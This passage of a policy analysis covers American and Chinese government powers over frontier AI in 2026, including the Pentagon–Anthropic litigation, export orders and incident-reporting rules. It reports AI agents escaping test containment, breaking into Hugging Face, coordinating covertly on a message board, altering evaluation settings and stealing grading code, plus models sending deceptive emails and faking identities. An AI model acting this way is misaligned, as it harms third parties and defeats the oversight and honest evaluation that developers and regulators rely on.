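The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the likely basis plausible, and his view carries some extra weight because he had filed a brief on Anthropic's side in its dispute with the Pentagon. Its strength depends on what exactly Commerce was controlling:

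- **Weights** fit the law best, since they are the technology itself. But the weights of a model that customers use over the internet never leave the company's servers, so this kind of control would mostly hit the developer's foreign researchers, including some who might be needed to fix the fault.
- **Outputs** could count as controlled technology if they contain the information needed to build, say, a cyberweapon.
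- **Remote use** is the weakest ground. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software online, and the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to change that.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* adds that the law ties these letters to activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction, and calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented.

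An export order cannot formally stop an American company from training a model or serving Americans. The order affecting Anthropic worked as a shutdown only because the company could not separate its American users from its foreign ones. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider checking their users' nationality, and a developer that did so could keep its domestic service running under another such order. The export act also exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from most ordinary court review, so a company has few arguments against an order beyond constitutional ones.

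### Procurement bans and invention secrecy

Any government agency can stop buying from a company. Two procurement statutes also let the defence secretary exclude a company deemed a "supply chain risk" from sensitive systems, including those that contractors supply. Neither statute lets the government run a model or keep it off the civilian market, but a large supplier could lose a lot of money. The most recent comparable use is the Anthropic case below.

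The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is the narrowest of the six. When a defence agency finds that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the patent office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. Orders last a year, but officials can renew them, and several thousand are in force. In 1978 the National Security Agency obtained one against George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had designed a cipher device. The government withdrew it within months after protests. The act would rarely affect a frontier developer, because it applies only to inventions in patent applications, and these companies keep their weights and best training methods as trade secrets.

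### Youngstown and the limit on seizure

None of these six powers clearly allows a president to take over private companies, as Truman tried to do in April 1952, during the Korean War. Hours before a national steelworkers' strike was due to begin, he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' managers kept their jobs but formally worked for the government. The companies sued at once, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. Truman gave the mills back and the strike went ahead.

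Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the court held that a presidential order needs a basis in an act of Congress or in the Constitution, and that President Truman's order to seize the steel mills had neither. Courts now mostly follow Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which ranks presidential power by what Congress has done. A president is strongest when acting with Congress's authority and weakest when acting against its will. Where Congress has been silent, Jackson thought the outcome would depend more on events than on legal theory. The steel seizure fell into the weakest group because in 1947 Congress had rejected a power to seize plants in labour disputes, and Truman had not met the conditions of the existing seizure laws.

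Suppose that, two days after the blackout, the president sends officials to take over the San Francisco developer's weights and servers without citing a statute. The government's lawyers would argue that the case falls in the middle of Justice Jackson's three categories of presidential power, because Congress has never addressed the takeover of an AI developer. A strike, like the one that led Truman to seize the steel mills in 1952, develops slowly and can be foreseen. An agent still loose in the power grid is an attack in progress, and few lawyers doubt that a president may repel a sudden attack.

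The developer would answer that Congress has not been silent. It let the requisition power lapse, limited IEEPA to foreign threats, limited control of wire communications to war, and has passed no licensing law for AI. If the developer had also offered to switch everything off itself, a seizure would be hard to justify as necessary.

The government would probably win in court during the first few days, but its case would be much weaker after that. Judges are reluctant to interrupt an emergency search, but once a month had passed with no sign of a running copy, the president would be holding a private company for reasons of policy, as Truman did. The Fifth Amendment would also require the government to pay for what it took, and a leading developer is worth hundreds of billions of dollars. *Youngstown* does not forbid nationalisation, and if Congress passed an act authorising it in the week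 after the blackout, the president would be in the strongest position under Jackson's test.

### The Pentagon's demands on Anthropic

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in 2026 tested several of these limits. Most of its facts are undisputed and appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 won an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users permitted offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

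In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop all restrictions on the use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of them but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill autonomously and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

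Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the whole government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and force it to comply. The judge later pointed out that the two threats were hard to reconcile. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On the 27th Trump told every federal agency in a social media post to stop using the company's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic.

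The formal designations followed on 3 March, under both procurement statutes. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave departments 180 days to remove Claude. Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract, wrote the four-page risk assessment, in which he called Anthropic a hostile party. On 4 March he emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

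### Two designations, two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the 2018 statute sends challenges straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate one |
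| Court | Federal district court, Northern California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
| While the case ran | Suspended from March | In force throughout |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by denying it a prior hearing. The designation also failed to meet its legal requirements. The regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael was the under secretary for research. Nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered a milder measure. Hegseth's ban on all commerce with Anthropic had no basis in the statute, which covers only sensitive national security systems.

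The government's account of the danger had also changed. In mid-March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. A week after that warning, Michael wrote only about the risk in future updates. Lin ordered a permanent end to the measures but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

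Anthropic lost one claim in California. It had argued, citing *Youngstown*, that Trump had no authority to order every agency to drop its products. Lin ruled that a few passing references to procurement statutes did not prove that the president had clearly exceeded his constitutional powers. Telling agencies which software to use is very different from seizing a steel mill, so the ruling does little to weaken *Youngstown* as a defence against seizure. But it suggests that a company would have to show in some detail how Congress had denied the president the power he was using.

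The appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about the other statute. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk in the continued use of Claude. On the main legal question, the majority concluded that a supply chain risk does not require bad intent. It read "manipulate" to mean merely to operate or control skilfully, so that the test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, concluding that Congress had aimed the law at deliberate subversion by deceptive means, and that under the majority's reading any contractor able and willing to enforce its own contract terms could be a risk.

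CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, so its alarm about the ruling is unsurprising. But Henderson's point is hard to rebut on the facts, because Anthropic could enforce its restrictions only through the contract. The Pentagon's best argument is about dependence. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that favours the Pentagon's position, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that the military faces operational uncertainty when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over its lawful uses. That is a good reason to change supplier, but a weaker one for forbidding other companies from using the old supplier in their military work.

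On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive.

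If the September ruling stands, a president would have strong leverage over any developer that sells to the government. Anthropic estimated, also without rebuttal, that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. After an incident, a developer that refused to give the military an unrestricted copy of its agent could face the same measures. They would be less useful against a company that wanted to keep selling a dangerous model to the public.

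### Courts and states: the contrast with China

Ant and Didi accepted their penalties without suing the regulators. Anthropic won its first injunction, from a single judge, within three weeks of filing, before the 180-day period for removing Claude had ended.

Suing does not guarantee that the order stops. On 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the second designation during the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against court interference in how the military obtains AI during a war. A blackout affecting three million people would weigh in the government's favor in much the same way. An order may also be over by the time a court can block it. Commerce lifted its June export order after 18 days, about as long as Anthropic needed to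 win its first injunction. Congress can also narrow the courts' role. Section 3252 bars court review when the government limits disclosure of its decision, although a commentary in Lawfare, a legal publication, argued that Anthropic had several ways around the bar, and the California court did hear the case.

State governments are the other difference. The Party secretary of Hebei could not keep a model switched off after Beijing had cleared it, but in the United States a state attorney general could sue the San Francisco developer, and a state judge could order it to keep the agent offline even if the White House wanted it running again. California and New York have also passed laws that, among other things, require frontier developers to report serious incidents. In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Until those challenges succeed or Congress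 overrides the laws, a president cannot consolidate control of frontier AI just by getting federal agencies to agree.

### Three forecasts of government control

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a government takeover in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected some form of government-led project by 2027 or 2028, with the leading laboratories merged or working under contract and a few hundred researchers in a secure facility. He argued that AI would reach roughly human level around 2027 and, by automating AI research, go far beyond it soon afterwards. He also argued that the resulting systems would decide the military balance, that private laboratories could not protect them from Chinese spies, and that officials would not leave them to start-ups once they understood this.

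His dates have not yet passed, and the speed of progress since 2024 has made the first premise look less far-fetched. The fourth premise is the weak one, because officials could take the danger seriously and still not want a single project. They can get secrecy, early access and even a veto over releases through contracts and letters like the one in June, without merging rival companies and risking the loss of their researchers. A project of this size would also need funding from Congress, whereas the executive order of June 2026 relied on existing budgets, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains.

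Convergence Analysis, a research group, called its alternative "soft nationalisation" in 2024. Its forecast starts from the same growing concern about national security but assumes that Washington will pick the least disruptive tool for each problem. Control would then grow gradually through reporting rules, security requirements, restrictions on customers and government representation inside the companies, while shareholders keep their shares. The June export order fits this forecast well. Some company leaders would accept a formal version of this control. Rozenshtein notes that, days before the order arrived, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside testers found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism.

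Government control has gone down as well as up, which is a problem for the forecast. Trump revoked Biden's reporting rules, Commerce lifted its limits on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and a judge threw out one of the two Anthropic designations. The forecast is also hard to falsify unless someone specifies in advance how much control would count, since almost any new rule could be counted as confirming it.

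Those who expect continued private control point to the same reversals. They assume that companies will keep raising capital and moving faster than any agency could, that both parties will fear losing ground to China, and that courts and lobbyists will wear down whatever an administration attempts. These assumptions fit ordinary politics quite well, but after a catastrophe they could all stop holding for a few months. Ten weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress stopped airlines from hiring private companies to screen passengers and gave the job to federal employees, more than 40,000 of them within about a year. But airport screening is much easier to take over than AI training, and the same Congress kept the airlines private and gave them billions of dollars in aid.

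## How Washington responded to the AI incidents of 2026

AI frightened American officials several times in 2026, and their reactions are the best available evidence on the three forecasts of government control. The evidence is thin, because a single administration dealt with the same few companies each time, and each reaction shaped the next. But it does allow a comparison between two periods. In spring and early summer, officials worried about what criminals or foreign spies might do with a new model. From July, they also had to deal with AI agents that had already broken into other companies' computers during tests.

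### Mythos and Executive Order 14409

In April, while fighting the Pentagon in court, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. It gave the model only to selected partners, such as technology companies and banks. O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and outgoing Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell soon called an urgent meeting to warn Wall Street's chief executives about the model.

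By early May the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting every new model before release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted a weaker version, in which the government would see new models first but could not block them.

The weaker version of the order narrowly won. Trump invited company leaders to watch him sign an order on 21 May, then called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a call that morning from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly passed on an industry fear that voluntary reviews would turn into licensing and give China the lead. Frazier and Rozenshtein point out that the draft already ruled out licensing. They also warn that without a settled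 process the White House would improvise when an AI-based attack came, which they call "a recipe for overreach".

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June without a ceremony. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the text nearly identical to the leaked draft. The most obvious change was a cut in the review period from 90 days to 30.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, describes a review in which the National Security Agency (NSA) leads classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and a developer may ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model, and may choose those partners together with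 officials. Under section 3(c), none of this authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The Congressional Research Service noted that developers might decline to take part and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried about the NSA director's discretion, telling O'Brien that the government could "weaponize" it against companies it was clashing with, such as Anthropic.

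The order also deals almost entirely with hacking. Its one passage on AI agents directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use them to break into computers, so the drafters evidently had human culprits in mind.

### An order for Anthropic, a request for OpenAI

The Commerce Department's export order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came ten days later. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that it arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after Fable 5 launched. The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials were worried that people could get round the model's safeguards by asking it to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration and said it revealed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It complied,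 but argued that the same standard would halt nearly every new release in the industry. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, and the government published nothing that would let outsiders check the company's account.

Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, relays a Politico report that, before the government imposed limits, Amodei had resisted officials' requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. In late June, the government restored access to Mythos for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and it lifted the remaining limits on June 30. Anthropic promised to give federal reviewers its frontier models before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's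 safeguards.

Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved, and OpenAI agreed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", according to the Miami Herald. OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June, and the administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

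In July the government began to influence which partners get the strongest models first. Anthropic and OpenAI had each drawn up its own list of these partners. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* relays a CNBC report, based on two anonymous sources, that the lists would need approval through Gold Eagle, the software-flaw clearinghouse created under the June order. An official disputed this, telling CNBC that companies took part voluntarily and that the White House did not approve releases. Moonshot launched its Kimi K3 model the same day, and Sacks wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race."

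### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The break-in resembles the hypothetical blackout, but the victim was a software company and nobody was hurt.

The trouble had begun about two months earlier, in early May. Two OpenAI researchers described it at a security conference in August (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Agents in an evaluation of an unreleased model struggled to finish security tasks within the rules and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board, where agents shared partly working attacks and handed out tasks.

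METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another communicated on the board, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation scored them, rather than stealing the answers. OpenAI also disclosed that on 19 July five agents, building on the work of others, ran commands on the company's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account.

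The first federal reaction was to monitor the incident, according to Revell's 23 July report, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (2026). No order like the one against Anthropic became public.

Other companies then disclosed similar cases. Anthropic reported four in which Claude models got into outside systems during tests that should have had no internet access. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's systems after a testing contractor misconfigured the evaluation, and Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered real companies' systems during tests. Nolan reports that the British government's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in its own evaluations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These included sending deceptive emails and inventing identities on GitHub, a site for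 sharing code. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some safeguards, so its figures are weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

### A secret framework and a moral pledge

On 4 August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House to agree on the review process that Trump had ordered in June. The order had set a 60-day deadline, so the meeting would probably have happened even without the Hugging Face break-in. By mid-October the administration had still not published the result (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

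Details of the framework come from people who were briefed on it. According to Nolan, it reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing said neither phrase was clearly defined. Developers can hand over a nearly finished model for up to 30 days. The government would keep it in a high-security environment, log all access and limit its use by the company's own employees.

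That last condition could matter most, because companies use their best models internally for months before selling them, and the break-in involved a model that OpenAI had not released. But OpenAI's agents started leaving notes in May, long before a review of a nearly finished model would have begun.

The framework exempts open-weight models, as *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) first reported. American developers of open models therefore face less delay, but some told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval. The exemption also covers the Chinese releases that worry Washington most, although Moonshot and DeepSeek were unlikely to volunteer for an NSA review anyway. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a coalition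 of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the framework's text published.

The next step was a public promise. On 29 September Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that the companies should set up:

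1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it hacks or gets into systems in ways nobody intended.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all three groups and makes sure the company acts on them.

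Banks use a similar structure, which has caught many problems and missed some major ones. Its value depends on what happens when an auditor finds a fault and the company disagrees. According to Mascellino, findings go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers reports them to the government. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Amazon and Microsoft, which host much of American frontier AI, were not among the six signatories.

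The American nuclear industry shows how far self-regulation can go. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, power companies founded an institute that inspects and grades their plants, and poor grades can raise a plant's insurance costs. But the power companies also need a federal licence to operate, which gives them a strong reason to cooperate. The AI companies promised to meet regularly and develop standards, and accepted that some of the measures might eventually become law.

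### The Super Intelligence Force

In early October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump said it would consult groups including consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

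*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) names three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025; Scott Kupor, who took over the federal personnel office that year; and Emil Michael of the Pentagon. The force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle the technology. That period ends around 12 February 2027. Members agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". According to a White House account, they did not discuss new laws or rules.

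That week the four leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification, "inadequate corrective action" or a failure to take responsibility. The force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael, who in March wrote the risk assessment that called Anthropic a hostile party, is to build the system through which laboratories give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. He would receive Anthropic's reports of its own failures.

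### California, Congress and the president

California sued OpenAI on 16 November without waiting for the task force, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI had called the break-in a "warning shot". If the state wins, a judge could decide how the company must test its agents, whatever Clayton's task force recommends. The lawsuit also gives OpenAI's lawyers a reason to be careful about what the company writes in a voluntary report.

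Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information about the framework. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight under a civilian-led federal framework. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor, said the job "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Other proposals include the AI Kill Switch Act and, according to the Congressional Research Service, a House bill that would require testing of certain models before deployment and a draft bill on transparency and security testing. Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December.

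Trump continued to oppose AI regulation, telling foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to a Bloomberg report. Yet in the summer his own officials had decided which companies could use GPT-5.6 during its preview. The two positions can be reconciled, since a rule would also have constrained the officials.

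### Is this de facto licensing?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the fullest argument that the United States now has licensing in practice. The argument rests on a sequence of events: the government switched off one company's models, a rival agreed two weeks later to limit its own launch, and officials then cleared that launch. The think tank concedes that another administration might have restricted Mythos too, but it objects to a president holding this power without a statute, published standards or a right of appeal.

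Critics on the right reached a similar view. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the arrangement an involuntary preapproval regime and adds that nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The agreement is less impressive than it looks because both sides had reasons to use the label: Thierer dislikes regulation, and the Center for American Progress distrusts Trump. Conner, whose October article in Lawfare uses the same label, also wrote the Center's piece.

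There are three serious counterarguments. No model is known to have failed a review, and both companies resumed their launches within three weeks. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been cooperating before Anthropic's models went offline, so fear of the same treatment may not explain OpenAI's consent. And Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully impose a permit system without statutory backing, and that courts would quickly block any attempt.

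A company can sue over an order, as Anthropic did over the Pentagon's designations, but it has little to sue over once it has accepted a request. Officials can therefore use requests to get what they could not safely impose, provided that companies believe an order might follow. Anthropic reportedly refused to withdraw Fable and then received an order, while OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 and received none.

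In June and July, companies needed the government's assent to release closed models with strong hacking abilities, so "de facto licensing" is accurate for that period. It is less clear whether they still need it. American companies kept releasing stronger models through the autumn, but the framework is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials cleared each one or only looked at it. This control also applies only when a finished model is released to customers, so it would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

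### Who gained control

| 2026 | What alarmed officials | Washington's response | Could companies refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June | Mythos could find software flaws on a large scale | Executive Order 14409, with a 30-day review | Yes |
| June | A reported way round Fable 5's safeguards | Export order, lifted after 18 days | No |
| June–July | GPT-5.6 had similar abilities to Mythos | Request for a limited launch, ended after 12 days | Formally |
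| July–August | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Monitoring, then the review framework already due | Formally |
| August–October | More models escaped from tests | The accord, the task force and a demand for incident reports | Yes, though the task force threatened consequences |

The government responded most harshly to a jailbreak that had caused no known harm, while the actual break-ins led mostly to meetings and promises. One possible explanation is that Fable 5 was on sale, so officials had a product to withdraw and an export law that covered foreign customers. OpenAI's agents were running on an unreleased model, and the damage had already happened. Another is that the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic and got on better with OpenAI. The backlash over June may also have made officials more cautious by July. There isn't enough evidence to separate these explanations,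 but all three suggest that the danger alone did not determine the response.

Control over frontier AI consolidated modestly in Washington. On the scale from being informed to owning, the government used the first three degrees: information, testing and approval of releases. It did not tell companies what to build, commandeer their computers or take shares in them. The limits on employees' use of a model under review come closest to the next degree, but they apply only when a developer submits the model. The White House now took part in decisions that OpenAI and Anthropic had each made alone, but the companies kept their weights, staff and training plans.

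Within the government, power over AI became concentrated around the president, but no one was clearly in charge. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide for people seeking government jobs in the field, calls power in the White House somewhat informal and quick to shift, and describes the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, as a central figure. The Commerce Department handled Fable, two White House offices handled GPT-5.6, the NSA director sets the threshold for review, and Clayton now leads the task force. Large companies also gained an advantage, because they have read the framework and their smaller competitors have not.

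All this fits the forecast of soft nationalisation better than Aschenbrenner's forecast of a single project. It also shows how easily such control could disappear. No statute supports the review process, and in May one phone call stopped a weaker process than the one officials were running by July.

### If people had died

The first night after the San Francisco blackout would probably look much like 12 June. The developer would switch off its models before anyone ordered it to, and Commerce would still send a letter. Officials would ask rival companies to hold back similar models, and OpenAI's conduct in June suggests that most would agree within a day or two.

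Restrictions would last longer after a deadly escape. In June the government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 in return for promises about testing and cooperation. After an escape, officials would want proof that the fault was gone, and the engineers might not have it. The longer American models stayed unavailable, the stronger Sacks's argument about China would become, since Kimi K3 appeared while American companies were still negotiating with the White House.

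The biggest difference from 2026 would be in Congress. Voluntary reviews survived that year because nobody outside the industry had suffered much. After an accident that left three million people without power in winter and killed some of them, Congress would already have pending bills to take up, and companies might prefer one federal statute to lawsuits from many states. Amodei already favours a legal power to block unsafe models. A law requiring approval before release, and probably before risky internal testing too, seems more likely than a government takeover of the laboratories. Trump could veto it, but a veto after a mass-casualty accident would be very damaging politically.

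This forecast is less reliable if the attacker is foreign. The president could use sanctions law as well as export controls, and would need Congress much less. The 2026 record suggests this administration moves fastest when it fears foreigners will misuse an American model. A deadly attack by Chinese or Russian hackers using such a model could therefore concentrate more power in the White House, and for longer, than an equally deadly accident.

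## Concealing or disclosing an AI incident

A government must know about an AI incident before it can take control of the system in response. In the first hours of the blackout, in Hebei or California, only a few engineers might know that an AI agent had caused it. Their employer would decide whom to tell, and any official it told would face the same decision.

### Four audiences

People can disclose an incident to some audiences and hide it from others, including their superiors, regulators, the public and foreign governments. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read employees' discussions of the company's technology. Executives told the staff and the board that April, but did not tell the FBI or the public because they believed that the hacker was a private individual and had taken no customer data. The New York Times first reported the breach in July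 2024.

China's rules on software flaws show how a state can require companies to report problems to it while limiting who else learns of them. Since September 2021, the maker of a network product has had to report a flaw in it to the industry ministry within two days, and nobody may disclose an unpublished flaw to a foreign organisation other than the product's maker. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program that runs on huge numbers of servers, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from a threat-sharing partnership for six months because the company had not also reported the flaw promptly to the ministry.

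After an AI incident, China's central government would probably punish an official who misled it as harshly as one who talked to a foreign reporter. It took the same approach to the Tianjin explosion, when one part of the state investigated thoroughly while another closed websites.

### The reporting clocks

China's general rule on cybersecurity incidents covers anyone who runs a network, while the American laws cover only developers of frontier models, and only critical safety incidents as defined in those laws.

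| | China, critical infrastructure | China, most other companies | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | November 2025 | November 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| First report due | 1 hour | 4 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Who receives it | The department responsible for that infrastructure, and the police | Provincial CAC | State Office of Emergency Services; urgent cases go to the police or another suitable authority | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; urgent cases as in California |
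| Passed upwards | To the national CAC and police ministry within 30 minutes, if grave | To the national CAC within 1 hour, if grave | At the state's discretion | At the state's discretion |
| What the public sees | Nothing by right | Nothing by right | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Anonymised annual summary from 2028 |

*China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025), a guide by the law firm Mayer Brown, gives the thresholds that trigger China's reporting deadlines. An incident becomes reportable if it stops a piece of critical infrastructure for ten minutes, exposes the personal data of a million people or causes a direct loss of more than five million yuan (about $700,000). A six-hour stoppage puts the incident in the most serious grade. A company that does not yet know the cause can report the basic facts first and send the rest later.

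In the Hebei blackout, the national CAC could therefore hear from the power company's side within about ninety minutes and from the developer's side within about five hours. An American power company would be about as fast, since utilities must alert the Energy Department within an hour of a cyberattack that interrupts supply. The developer in San Francisco would have much longer. Because a winter blackout threatens lives, it would have to report within 24 hours of discovering that its agent was involved. The California law, as published by the legal database Counsel Stack, lets the developer choose an appropriate authority for this urgent report, which could matter if it called a local police force that had never dealt with an AI model.

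No general federal law sets a deadline for AI developers to report incidents. The president's task force has warned them against "delayed notification", as Stan reported, but it has not defined what counts as a delay.

### Escapes that hurt nobody

Both countries' rules work worst for near misses. The Chinese measures count an event as an incident only if it does harm, according to China Law Library's English translation, *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*.

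Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An escape without casualties can still count if the model deceived its developer to subvert its controls, the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation and injured nobody. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law did not cover the incident and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, thought this was a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

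*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked for a stronger law although it had opposed the original. A company that has just been publicly embarrassed gains from a rule that makes its rivals disclose similar incidents, so the request is consistent with self-interest as well as a change of heart.

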